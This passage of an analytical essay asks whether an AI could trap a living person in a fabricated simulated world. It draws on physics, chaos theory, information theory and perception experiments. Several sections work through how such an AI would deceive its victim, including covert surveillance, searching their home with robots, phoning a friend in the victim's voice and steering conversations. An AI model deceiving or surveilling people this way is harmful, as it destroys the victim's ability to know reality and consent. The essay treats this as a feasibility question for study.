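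The weakest assumption is that the simulator needs this grid. Physicists already simulate neutrinos crossing the Earth without dividing the planet into cells as small as a neutrino's wavelength. Their programs follow each particle along its path and use random numbers to decide whether it collides with anything. Vazza calculates that if a simulator could handle neutrinos with time steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, roughly the shortest interval anyone has measured directly, the computing time for each simulated second would fall from millions of years to a few hours at most. He still considers the power requirement hopeless, but that estimate, too, includes the energy needed to erase information.

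On the other hand, one of his choices understates what the copy would need. He scales the information by area instead of volume, which gives only 10⁵¹ bits for the Earth. An ordinary three-dimensional grid with his spacing would divide it into nearly 10⁹⁰ cells. His figure for the low-resolution Earth is therefore neither a firm minimum nor a realistic estimate.

Vazza's critics have mostly attacked the idea of copying physics. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an essay whose authors also published a formal commentary on his paper, accepts that his three conclusions are probably correct but objects that Bostrom proposed simulating people's experience and computing physical detail only where someone looks. Vazza had answered that people who share a world and do experiments in it need a consistent model, which would soon grow into a simulation of the whole planet.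 The essay replies that he asserts this growth without demonstrating it. Vazza (2026) stood by his result in a post about the commentary.

His calculations support the claim that a perfect copy is impossible. The essay argues that a convincing copy would be enough, and it is right that he has not shown the growth to be necessary. Energy calculations cannot settle whether a simulation that needs little energy and computation would satisfy people, because that depends on what they notice.

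Another common objection is that the simulator might live in a universe with different laws. Vazza tested a million imaginary universes in which constants such as the speed of light and the strength of gravity had different values. In some of them, the low-resolution Earth could be simulated in real time on a modest power supply. This result is relevant to whether our whole universe is a simulation, but it does not help an AI that people build here, because its computers have to obey our physics.

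### Why quantum systems are hard for ordinary computers

The calculations so far have counted bits as though each one recorded a definite fact. Quantum physics makes the counting harder. An electron's spin, for example, has two basic states, "up" and "down", and can be in a combination of both. Physicists describe the combination by giving each basic state a number called an amplitude, and they use the amplitudes to calculate the probability of each measurement result.

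Two electrons have four joint spin states (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down), three have eight, and n have 2ⁿ. If the electrons are entangled, describing each one separately does not fully describe the group, so a classical computer needs a number, called an amplitude, for every joint state. Thirty electrons require about a billion amplitudes, which a good laptop can store. Three hundred require about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

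A classical computer can save memory by adding up the contributions of all possible sequences of intermediate states one at a time. But the number of sequences also grows exponentially, so the calculation would take impossibly long.

In 1982 the physicist Richard Feynman suggested getting around this by building the computer from quantum parts. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so 300 qubits can represent the joint state of 300 electron spins without anyone writing down the amplitudes. Lloyd later showed that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any quantum system whose parts interact only locally, as they do in nearly all known physics. The computer divides time into short slices and applies every local interaction in turn within each slice. Shorter slices make the result more accurate. Lloyd notes that the computer needs no more qubits than the original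 system has bits, and that the number of operations grows in proportion to the time simulated.

Lloyd did not know how much extra computation it would take to simulate the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, and nobody can calculate how much simulating quantum gravity would take without a complete theory of it. Some problems about quantum systems, such as finding the lowest-energy state of an arbitrary material, appear to be hard for quantum computers. A simulator can usually avoid these problems because real materials do not always reach their lowest-energy state.

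Quantum computers remove the exponential penalty, but they are still subject to the limits on memory, speed and heat. Vazza makes this point about his own figures, which already assume the fastest hardware that physics permits. An exact copy of a kilogram of matter would still need enough qubits to represent every state the kilogram could be in.

### The paper that was supposed to disprove *The Matrix*

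In autumn 2017, news sites reported that two physicists had proved we do not live in a simulation. The reports were based on *Quantized gravitational responses, the sign problem, and quantum complexity* (Ringel and Kovrizhin, 2017), a paper about quantum Monte Carlo, a family of methods for studying quantum systems on classical computers.

Quantum Monte Carlo avoids listing every amplitude. It rewrites the quantum system as a classical one with an extra dimension, gives each possible arrangement a weight, and samples arrangements at random in proportion to their weights. This works well if all the weights are positive, because they then behave like probabilities. For some systems, some of the weights are negative or complex, which physicists call the sign problem. The positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and the computer typically needs exponentially many samples to estimate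 the small remainder.

Sometimes the sign problem arises only from a poor choice of variables, and changing them removes it. Ringel and Kovrizhin proved that for certain systems no local change of variables, meaning one that mixes only nearby variables, can remove it. Their main example was the fractional quantum Hall effect, which occurs when electrons confined to a thin layer are very cold and in a strong magnetic field. The "gravitational responses" in the title describe mathematically how heat flows in such systems, and the experiments do not involve actual gravity.

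Their simplest proof is by contradiction. If all the weights were positive, every wave travelling along an edge of the material would have to be matched by one travelling the other way along the same edge. But in these systems, waves travel along each edge in only one direction, so the weights cannot all be positive.

The paper does not mention simulated universes, but much of the press coverage focused almost entirely on them. Boing Boing (2017) quoted an article in the science magazine *Cosmos*, which said that fears of living in the Matrix "can now be put to rest" because the necessary memory would take more atoms than the universe contains. *We're not living in a simulation, scientists confirm* (Hays, 2017), published by the news agency UPI, said that nobody could build a big enough computer. The claim about atoms is the 2ⁿ calculation, which physicists had known for decades and which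 applies only to a classical computer that stores every amplitude at once. Years later, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* repeats the claim as something Ringel and Kovrizhin had proved.

Ringel contributed to the misunderstanding. He reasoned in Popular Science's *Good news! We're probably not living in a computer simulation* that if a classical computer cannot simulate some phenomenon, we cannot be living inside a huge classical computer. He also told the magazine that if the simulators had quantum computers, "that completely dissolves our claims".

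In *Because you asked*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the paper a serious contribution to research on the sign problem, but gave four independent reasons why it could not rule out a simulated universe. First, it showed only that one method fails with one kind of adjustment, so other algorithms might still work. Second, most experts believed that classical computers cannot simulate quantum systems efficiently, but nobody had proved it, and a proof would also have settled a famous open problem in computer science. Third, the simulator could use a quantum computer. Fourth, a simulator with a classical computer could spend a trillion years computing each second that we experience.

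Taking longer over the computation would not help an AI fool a living person. The AI could instead use a quantum computer, though for most purposes it would not need one. Quantum effects average out in large, warm objects, so engineers can already predict how kettles, cars and buildings behave without calculating quantum amplitudes.

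## Can greater intelligence make up for missing information?

A simulator with unlimited memory, energy and time could calculate how any starting state of the world develops, but to copy this world it would still have to find out what state the world is in now. Similarly, a physicist can calculate how quickly any cup of coffee cools, but needs a thermometer to learn how warm a particular cup is.

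Information theory makes this exact. Let S be an unknown fact about the world, D the data that the simulator has collected, and f(D) anything it computes from those data. The data processing inequality states that

I(S; f(D)) ≤ I(S; D)

where I(S; D) is the number of bits of information that D carries about S. Reasoning can extract information that is already in the data, but it cannot add any.

Suppose someone rolls a ten-sided die four times to choose a code and tells nobody the result. There are 10,000 possible codes, so the simulator is missing about 13.3 bits of information. Without data that correlate with the rolls, a superintelligence has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing the code, the same as anyone else. It would do much better if the person had thought of the code themselves, because people favour birthdays and simple patterns.

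### How long a prediction lasts

A simulator might hope to measure the world approximately and calculate the rest. This works for systems in which small errors stay small. In a chaotic system they grow exponentially, so that an initial error δ₀ becomes about δ₀e^(λt) after time t. The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. A prediction remains useful until the error reaches the largest that the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting δ₀e^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for t gives

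t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ / δ₀)

*Predictability*, a review by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, points out that the time t over which a forecast stays accurate depends mainly on λ, the rate at which errors grow, and only very weakly on the initial error. Making the initial measurement a thousand times more accurate adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to t, however accurate the measurement already was.

The essay *You can't predict a game of pinball* gives a simple example. A ball bounces between three round posts, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the others. Because the posts are curved, two balls on slightly different paths leave a post at different angles, and the distance between them grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If we count time in bounces, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6. Once the error reaches 2 cm, nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next post.

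| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 11.9 |

Each row improves the measurement a thousandfold and gains 4.3 bounces. The same improvement can gain much more time in slower systems. The Solar System is also chaotic, with a 1/λ of about 5 million years (Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen, *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, 2020), so a thousandfold improvement would gain about 35 million years there.

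In turbulent air, better measurement may gain almost nothing. Air contains eddies of many sizes, and the small ones turn faster, so small errors also grow faster. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, explain that the formula holds only while the error is smaller than the speed of the smallest eddies. For larger errors, a rough calculation gives the limit. An error takes about one turn of an eddy to spread to eddies twice as large, and halving an eddy's size multiplies its turning time by about 0.63. If the largest eddies turn in time T, an error that starts in arbitrarily small eddies therefore reaches them after about

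T(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) ≈ 2.7T

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz concluded in 1969 that such a fluid is predictable only for a limited time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Real air has a smallest size of eddy, but that hardly makes it easier to predict. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024) reports that in a simplified model of turbulence, the random jostling of molecules changes the largest eddies within the time they take to turn over a few times.

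Forecasters usually put the limit for predicting weather at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged this using GraphCast, an AI weather model. For dates throughout 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to bring GraphCast's forecasts closer to the weather that followed. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. But the method needs up to 32 days of later weather as input, which no forecaster has. Each adjustment took about four hours on a single graphics processor, so computing power was not the obstacle. Some of the adjustments also made up for GraphCast's faults, since the same starting conditions reduced a second AI model's error by at most 21%. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such conditions in time to use them.

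### Measurements that nobody can make

Some systems are so chaotic that no physically meaningful measurement would be precise enough to predict them. Boekholt and colleagues simulated three equal masses that start at rest and fall towards each other, using 1,212 starting arrangements. They ran each simulation until one body escaped, then reversed the motion and ran it back. If the bodies did not return to their starting positions, rounding errors had made the calculation unreliable.

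About half the runs failed at roughly the accuracy of ordinary computer arithmetic. Greater accuracy helped, but slowly. If ε is the numerical error that the program tolerates, the fraction f of runs that failed was

log₁₀ f ≈ 0.029 log₁₀ ε + 0.15

They applied this to three black holes about a parsec (3.3 light years) apart, each with a million times the Sun's mass. A parsec is about 10⁵¹ Planck lengths, so they set ε to 10⁻⁵¹, which gives an f of about 0.05. Predicting the outcome of up to 5% of such systems would therefore require knowing the starting positions to better than a Planck length.

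That figure applies to black holes that start at rest. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, found that it rises to about 30% for black holes already moving around each other, and to about 50% for dust grains. They add that the pull of other objects in the universe usually disturbs these systems by more than a Planck length anyway. But *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) describes regions of starting positions, scattered among the chaotic ones, where a tiny disturbance does not change the outcome.

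Quantum physics sets a limit long before the Planck length. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the uncertainties in an object's position and momentum satisfy

Δx Δp ≥ ħ/2

so preparing the position more precisely makes the momentum less certain. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated how quickly collisions magnify this. In a game of billiards, the smallest possible uncertainty is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, and after eight collisions it is as large as the radius of a ball. In air and water, it dominates almost from the first collision between molecules.

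The pinball essay uses the same principle to argue that nobody could ever predict more than 12 bounces, but this limit is too low. The principle allows an object as heavy as a pinball to have a position far more precise than the width of an atom. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, Albrecht and Phillips's formula gives a limit of about 21 bounces. The essay's general point still holds, because no amount of intelligence would raise that limit.

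A simulator with a huge quantum computer would meet a further obstacle if it tried to load an exact copy of the real flat, because the no-cloning theorem forbids copying an unknown quantum state. The theorem has a short proof:

1. Suppose a machine could copy any qubit onto a blank one. It would turn 0 into the pair 00, and 1 into the pair 11.
2. Quantum physics is linear, which means that a combination of two states develops into the same combination of their results. The machine would therefore turn an equal combination of 0 and 1 into an equal combination of 00 and 11.
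3. Two separate copies of the original qubit would instead be an equal combination of 00, 01, 10 and 11.
4. These are different states, so the machine has failed to copy the qubit.

The simulator could move the state into its computer by quantum teleportation, but this destroys the state of the original. Ordinary facts can be copied repeatedly without this loss, for example by photographing the inside of a drawer.

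Even complete data might not be enough for a forecast. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if finding its result takes nearly as much work as going through every step. Astronomers can calculate an eclipse a century ahead without working through each day in between, but some patterns in the Game of Life seem to have no such shortcut. A simulator could foresee the outcome of an irreducible process only by running it faster than nature does. This seriously limits forecasting, but a simulator fabricating a flat only has to compute events as fast as the person inside would experience them.

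### How much a superintelligence could infer

People may still greatly underestimate how much information their data contain, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that sends one bit per second to an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The first message lasts about seven weeks and contains 4,194,304 bits. From this and a few later messages, sent ten years apart, people work out that the messages are pictures of another universe, and then discover its physics. They later outwit the slow-thinking aliens who sent the pictures. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

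In the story, Yudkowsky acknowledges the theoretical limits. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and it provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He argues that human scientists do not come anywhere near these limits.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that a webcam could not supply the right evidence. A video of two falling apples shows them accelerating downwards, not towards each other, which seems to count against the idea that masses attract. Two small apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls and a shielded balance to measure such a force. titotal illustrated the article with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer-generated.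 Nobody could deduce general relativity from them, because the software that made them did not include it.

The reply argues convincingly that a superintelligence would not find the theory probable after three frames, but Yudkowsky claimed only that it would think of the theory. Either way, the dispute is about the laws of physics, which can be stated briefly and affect everything. Any falling object is some evidence about gravity. The contents of a particular drawer affect almost nothing outside it, so a superintelligence could understand physics perfectly and still not know that the drawer contains a torch.

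Commenters on the pinball essay had a similar disagreement, over whether simulation can replace experiment. One argued that an AI could not design a deadly virus by computation alone and would need many laboratory experiments. Another answered that people had designed an mRNA vaccine in two days, although testing and manufacturing it took a year or more. But the vaccine's designers could work that quickly, without new experiments, because decades of earlier laboratory research had already supplied the facts they needed.

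A stronger objection, from the longest comment, is that a mind can often control what it cannot predict. Professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable, as the essay acknowledges. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a pendulum that rapid vibration holds upright. A simulator has far more control than a pinball player because it sets the weather outside a fabricated flat and does not have to predict it.

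The simulated weather only has to behave like real weather. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos limits prediction at every level of intelligence, but notes that imitating the typical behaviour of a simple chaotic system is relatively easy. For example, the least and most accurate simulations in the black-hole study often disagreed about how long a particular trio of black holes would stay together, but a statistical test could not distinguish the two sets of results. Heninger and Johnson warn that imitation is harder when the typical behaviour itself changes unpredictably.

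### What the simulator has to know

The fabricated flat can therefore differ from the real one in many details. Raindrops can run down the window along paths no real drop took. If the person tosses a coin, the simulator can choose heads, because there is no correct result to compare it with. It can also invent a cupboard next door that the person has never opened.

The simulator has much less freedom with a person's own drawers. If they keep a spare key under the tea towels, the key must be there. They may not remember how many pens are in the desk, so any number from five to fifteen will do. But they would notice if their grandmother's letter was missing, and if they know it well, the simulator has to reproduce its wording and handwriting.

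A private memory can expose the simulation only if the person can check it against something in the simulated world. The simulator doesn't need to know about a daydream the person never mentioned, because nothing in the flat could contradict it. But if the person once scratched their initials under the desk and told nobody, they can look for the initials, which the simulator may not have known to include.

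Imitating someone's friend depends partly on style and partly on facts. The simulator only has to produce something the friend might have said, in her voice and with her sense of humour, rather than predict what she would really say today. But if the person mentions a joke that only the two of them know, there may be just one acceptable reply.

These cases suggest a condition on the simulator's knowledge:

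- If the observer can check something and already knows the answer, even roughly, the simulator must produce an answer that the observer will accept.
- It can invent everything else, as long as the inventions are plausible and agree with one another.

The simulator has to know whatever the observer both knows and can check, but it does not need to know more about the world than the observer does. It also has to know the limits of the observer's knowledge, which the observer has automatically. For example, if it does not know whether the observer has ever looked behind a wardrobe, it cannot safely invent what is there.

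Small gaps in this knowledge add up. If each check has a probability e of exposing the simulator, and the checks are independent, the simulator goes undetected through k checks with probability (1 − e)^k. With a 1% risk per check, it has only a 37% chance of going undetected through a hundred checks. For a 99% chance of going undetected through a thousand, it must reduce the risk to about one in 100,000 per check.

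The simulator can also learn from the observer as it goes along. Suppose the observer used the dice to choose the code for a safe. The simulator can open the door whatever code they enter, and this will seem right unless they entered a wrong one, by mistake or on purpose. Fooling them would be harder if they had also written the code on a card and sealed it in an envelope, because the simulator would then have to supply the digits itself. A simulated friend might get other facts out of them by asking innocent questions.

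For a simulated observer, the condition is much easier to meet, because the observer's memories are already in the simulator's storage.

### Where the gaps would be

To deceive a living person, a simulator could collect most of what it needs by surveillance. Phones and cameras would supply voices and faces, and a robot could search the person's home while they were out. But surveillance covers only the period since it began and what the sensors can detect. A camera can record what a jar looks like, but not how stiff its lid is or how the cupboard smells.

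Photographs, messages and bank statements go back further. They may show that the person bought a torch, but probably not which drawer it ended up in. They probably reveal little about in-person conversations or the childhood of anyone who grew up before smartphones.

Inference can fill in whatever is typical, such as cutlery in a kitchen drawer. In the forum discussion *To MIRI-style folk, you can’t simulate the universe from the beginning*, one participant considers what a neighbour was thinking at noon yesterday. Nobody else can know this, but others can form a reasonable range of guesses. A range is enough for the simulator if the observer would accept many answers, but not if the observer would accept only one, as with a private joke.

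The participants also disagreed about whether a large enough computer could reconstruct the past. One thought it might be possible in principle to compute all of history. Another replied that nobody will ever recover, to five decimal places, the temperature of a particular patch of air at the moment the apple touched Newton's head, because heat has scattered the evidence. Whether a remembered event can be reconstructed depends on whether it left a lasting trace. A search of the flat would find the initials under the desk, but a remark that someone whispered twenty years ago may survive only in the brains of the two people who were there.

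The simulator could ask the real friend, who is one of those two people, perhaps by phoning her in the other person's voice. Her manner would be harder to capture completely, because recordings of her calls might not show how she behaves when the two of them are alone. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that some things about human brains are unpredictable even to an arbitrarily intelligent mind. This is less of a problem for imitating the friend than for predicting what she will do, since real friends also say unexpected things.

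If the friend has forgotten the remark or has died, the only record left is in the brain of the person the simulator wants to deceive. No existing method can read an arbitrary memory out of a living brain. Without such a method, the simulator would have to guess or steer the conversation away from the subject.

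## How much must be simulated to satisfy a human observer?

Even a simulator that knows what is in every drawer of a person's flat has to turn that knowledge into sights, sounds and touches fast enough to keep up with the person's movements. In 1991 Daniel Dennett argued that no deceiver could do this while giving the victim real freedom to explore. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that a convincing world would need so little computation that most of the total would go to simulating the minds inside it.

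### A finger in the sand

Dennett makes his argument in a passage of *Consciousness Explained*, which *Are you a Brain in a Vat* reproduces. His evil scientists begin with easy effects that only require playing recordings. They feed music into the brain's auditory nerves, imitate signals from the missing inner ear to indicate that the body is lying down, and stimulate the nerves of the skin to produce the feeling of warmth on the belly and sand against the back. The victim seems to wake up on a beach, blind and paralysed.

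They then let the victim wiggle one finger. How the sand feels now depends on how the victim chooses to move the finger. Dennett thinks the scientists could not calculate the right sensation as the finger moves, because even the fastest computer would be too slow. Nor, in his view, could they prepare every possible response in advance, because there would be too many to store, a problem he calls a combinatorial explosion.

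He is clearly right about storage. If the finger can move in ten different ways and the victim chooses again ten times a second, there are 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of movements after nine seconds. Lloyd estimates that all the matter and radiation in the universe could hold about that many bits.

But the victim carries out only one of those sequences, so a simulator that calculates each response when the movement happens has to produce just ninety. Dennett compares the scientists to experimental novelists who let readers toss a coin after every chapter and soon had too many chapters to write. A novelist who waited for each toss before writing the next chapter would need only one version of it. Video games already work like this, calculating the next picture from the current state of the game and the button the player has just pressed.

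Whether the scientists can calculate fast enough depends on how much computation each response takes. Dennett gives no figure, as the opening post of the forum discussion *Dennett’s “Consciousness Explained”* complains, but he does say that a sceptic who spends a second or two hefting, scratching and tasting a dubious coin takes in more information than a Cray supercomputer could organise in a year. Bostrom estimates that the human senses together take in at most about 10⁸ bits per second, so two seconds with the coin would supply at most 2 × 10⁸ bits. A Cray of that period could perform roughly two billion operations per second, or 6 × 10¹⁶ in a year. Dennett's comparison therefore holds only if each bit takes more than 300 million operations to work out. Even if it does, a single powerful graphics card can now do a Cray's yearly work in about ten minutes.

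Other participants in the forum discussion thought Dennett meant that the scientists would have to anticipate every observation the victim might make, and was not talking about the rate of information. This is again the problem of preparing for every branch, which the scientists can avoid by waiting to see what the victim does.

### What survives of Dennett's objection

Touch is still difficult to simulate because sand pushes back differently depending on how hard a finger presses, whereas a picture looks much the same however hard someone stares at it. A finger dragged through a handful of fine sand might disturb half a million grains. If the simulator followed each grain in a million steps per second, at a thousand operations per step, it would need 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That is demanding but feasible for a few graphics cards, and the simulator could take shortcuts because the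 skin cannot feel most of the grains individually.

Responding quickly enough may be harder for a simulator than handling the total amount of computation. Engineers who build devices that imitate touch usually update the force about a thousand times a second, because slower updates can make a hard surface feel soft or shaky. A simulator connected directly to the brain would have more time. Nerve signals take roughly 20 milliseconds to travel each way between the brain and the hand, so a simulator that intercepted a command as it left the brain would have about 40 milliseconds before the brain expected to feel anything.

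Dennett suggests avoiding the calculation by using real objects. Flight simulators put the pilot in a real cockpit and tilt it with hydraulics. A counterfeit coin is easy to make, but he thinks a coin made only of nerve signals is "beyond human technology now and probably forever". An AI with robots could furnish a room with real chairs and fake only the view from the window. But it would have to build and move the objects, which would limit how quickly it could change the scene.

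Dreams seem to be a strong counterexample to Dennett because, as the forum's opening post points out, a brain weighing about 1.4 kilograms produces them every night. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) makes a similar point and adds that dreamers usually fail to notice even fantastic anomalies. But dreamers are also bad at checking things, so dreams show how little detail can satisfy an impaired mind. Fooling someone in that state is closer to mind control than to simulation. A simulation would have to be much better than a dream to fool someone who was fully awake.

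### Detail on demand

Bostrom's simulator saves computation by producing fine detail only when an observer is about to look at it. It can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and reduce distant stars to the few properties people can measure. Large objects in inhabited places may need continuous simulation. The simulator can wait to invent a plausible microscopic view until someone uses a microscope, because the viewer usually cannot check that view against the rest of the microscopic world.

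Bostrom makes an exception for devices that turn unseen microscopic events into results that people can verify. His main example is a computer. Nobody can see a laptop's transistors working, but if the laptop multiplies two numbers, its owner can check the answer on paper. He therefore thinks that a simulation may have to represent computers down to their individual logic elements. Less detail would often be enough, because the owner sees only the results, which the simulator could produce by running the laptop's programs on its own hardware.

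Scientific and medical instruments raise the same difficulty. A blood-sugar meter has to show a higher reading after a large meal, and a second meter has to give a matching reading. The simulator needs a model of digestion good enough to predict both readings, but it doesn't need to track any sugar molecules.

To supply detail on demand, the simulator has to know where the observer is about to look. This is easy if it is also simulating the observer's brain, since, as Bostrom notes, it could then foresee shifts of gaze and attention. With a living person, it would have to track the eyes and react. Many commercial headsets already use a simple form of this called foveated rendering, which draws a sharp picture only around the point where the wearer is looking. *Resolution limit of the eye* describes a more careful version that removes only the detail too fine or too faint for an average eye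 to detect at each distance from that point.

Bostrom expects a superintelligent simulator to invent details and repair inconsistencies as it goes. If an observer still notices a fault, the simulator could edit the observer's brain or rewind the simulation, but these fixes work only on simulated observers. When a living person notices a fault, the simulator can at best offer an innocent explanation.

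### Bostrom's estimate

Bostrom used these savings to estimate how much computation it would take to simulate the whole mental history of humankind. His inputs were:

- 100 billion people
- 50 years of life per person
- 30 million seconds per year
- between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain

The lowest estimate of the computation needed to simulate a brain comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who calculated how much it takes to reproduce what the retina does and scaled that up to the whole brain. The highest is based on the number of synapses (the connections between neurons) and how often they fire. Bostrom accepts that a brain might need more computation if the inner workings of synapses matter, but he also expects savings because the brain probably uses many unreliable parts to do what a few reliable ones could.

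The first three inputs multiply to 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of human life, so the total is between 1.5 × 10³⁴ and 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations, 15 times the 10³³ to 10³⁶ that Bostrom published. An earlier error may have contributed to the gap. Bostrom's 2001 version used a year of only 3 million seconds, and its published total was already 15 times lower than its inputs implied. The 2003 version corrected the length of the year and raised the total tenfold, so the total was still 15 times too low.

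The error makes almost no difference to his argument. By the rough estimate he uses, a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. It could complete the corrected total in at most 15 millionths of a second, instead of the one millionth that his published figures imply. Simulating one second of Vazza's low-resolution Earth would take more than 10⁴⁵ times as many operations.

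A more serious weakness is that the estimate includes almost nothing for the world around the people. Bostrom argues that simulating everything people sense takes negligible computation, because 10⁸ bits per second is tiny compared with the activity of a brain. But this counts only the bits the simulator delivers, not the computation needed to work out what they should be. One high-resolution frame of an animated film contains about 2 × 10⁸ bits, and studios often spend many hours computing one. Games use shortcuts to produce similar pictures in a fraction of a second, so Bostrom's conclusion may still be right, but bandwidth alone does not establish it.

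To deceive a living person, the simulator has to compute only the surroundings and the other people in them. If it used Bostrom's method, each simulated person would need between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The fastest supercomputers already exceed 10¹⁸, enough for about ten to ten thousand simulated people, but nobody yet knows how to write the program.

Simulating a conversation partner may not require simulating a brain. A language model that uses 100 billion of its parameters at a time performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each word fragment it produces. At the speed of normal speech, that is about 10¹² operations per second, a hundredth of Bostrom's lowest estimate for a brain. This figure covers only the choice of words, and the simulator would also need to produce a face, a voice and the right memories.

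### Keeping the details consistent

Any detail the simulator adds later has to agree with everything the observer has already seen. Suppose the person in the flat notices a brown stain on the ceiling, which the simulator added to make the room look lived in. They might go upstairs to ask about a leak, look for the plumber's bill, or find a photograph of the same ceiling from last Christmas. Whatever they find has to fit the stain. If they had already seen the photograph and remember a clean ceiling in it, the leak must have happened after the photograph was taken.

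The simulator could reduce this risk by deciding on causes before it shows their effects. If it first decided that a pipe burst in March, the stain, the bill and the neighbour's apology would all follow from that event. This would require more work in advance, and much of it would be wasted because most people never look into what caused a stain.

A simulator could fairly easily keep a record of what it has shown. At 10⁸ bits per second, everything a person could sense in 50 years comes to about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ bits, which would fit on roughly a thousand large hard drives. Many games need less storage because they keep a single starting number and use it to recalculate the same terrain every time a player returns. It is harder to make each newly invented detail consistent with both the record and the ordinary laws of cause and effect.

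Schwitzgebel (2024) thinks that if we are simulated, there is a substantial chance that our world is small or brief. In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, he imagines a simulation of one city, surrounded by something like a false screen. People who leave the city stop existing until they return, with false memories of having been elsewhere. Chalmers replies that the need for consistency tends to turn small simulations into large ones.

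Chalmers argues that if a New Yorker returns from San Francisco with memories of streets, meals and conversations, something must have modelled the city in enough detail to produce them. The same applies to anyone the New Yorker phones, and those people will mention others, who may later appear on a video call. Chalmers finds no natural place to stop before the simulation includes most of the Earth and its people. He considers simulating more distant acquaintances in less detail, but doubts that they could interact convincingly with more detailed people. Even so, if we are in a simulation of some kind, he would give a probability of at least one in ten that it is a small one.

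The argument is much weaker when the observer is a living person deceived only briefly. Their memories already come from real life. The simulator can also invent details about other people on demand. If a simulated sister mentions her dentist, the simulator needs only a name and an anecdote until someone phones the dentist, but it must then keep to both. It might make a few hundred such commitments in an afternoon, but over several years it would make millions, and the person could compare any two of them.

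### What people fail to notice

The amount of detail needed also depends on what people notice. Suzuki, Wakisaka and Fujii (2012), in *Substitutional Reality System*, tried to make people mistake recordings for the present. They filmed a room with a panoramic camera. Each participant then sat where the camera had been, wearing a headset that showed live video from a camera on its front. While the participant turned their head, the experimenters secretly switched to the recording. The recorded view followed the participant's head movements as a live view would.

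In the recording, an experimenter walked in and asked simple questions, pausing for answers. All 21 participants answered as if he were there, and all said afterwards that they had not noticed the switch. The experimenters then played a recording of the participant walking into the same room earlier, which revealed the trick to everyone. Ten participants later saw another recording, in which the experimenter assured them that he was really there. Seven believed him. The other three had noticed that recordings sounded slightly different.

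One participant raised a hand in front of his face, against instructions, and could not see it. He decided he must be holding it outside his view. People may often explain away faults like this, which would help a simulator that cannot edit their memories. Participants who had believed the last recording were also often no longer sure whether what they saw was live when the experimenters switched back to the live view at the end.

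In a further experiment, ten people tried to detect the moment of the switch. They succeeded 76% of the time when their heads were still, but only 21% of the time when they were turning quickly. They also learned to recognise recordings with high accuracy from the lack of parallax, which is the shift of nearby objects against the background when the viewer moves. In the first experiment, nobody had thought of using parallax until the experimenters explained it.

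This success required very little computation, since the system cost about $30,000 and mostly played back video. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The participants stayed in their seats, and the experimenters had told them not to look down because their bodies were missing from the recordings. The live view was also poor, at 640 by 480 pixels and 16 frames per second. People failed to distinguish a recording from a live view of equally low quality, but making a headset look like ordinary sight is much harder.

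Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, tested how much of a scene a computer can degrade before people notice. They gave 160 people headsets with eye trackers and let them look around real places filmed in every direction, such as a symphony rehearsal. In the fifth scene, the colour away from the centre of their gaze faded over five seconds and stayed away for eight. The coloured area moved with their eyes. Each person saw one of four sizes:

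| Radius of the coloured area | People who did not notice |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

A circle with a radius of 10° covers less than 5% of the visual field. When the experimenters removed the colour again and pointed it out, everyone could see the change, so people had missed it through inattention and not because of a limit of the eye. In a second experiment, 20 people deliberately watched for the loss of colour. On average, they detected it half the time when it began about 37.5° from the centre of their gaze, and more often when it began closer in.

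These results are less encouraging for a deceiver than they sound. With the smallest coloured area, 70% of people noticed the missing colour within seconds, without being warned. Even with the largest, 17% noticed, which is far too many for a simulator that has to go undetected for days. Leaving out colour may be especially risky in a person's own home, because *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues, 2026) links memory of a scene to greater awareness of the colour at its edges. Removing only what the eye cannot detect, as foveated rendering tries to do, would be safer, because people cannot see it even when they concentrate.

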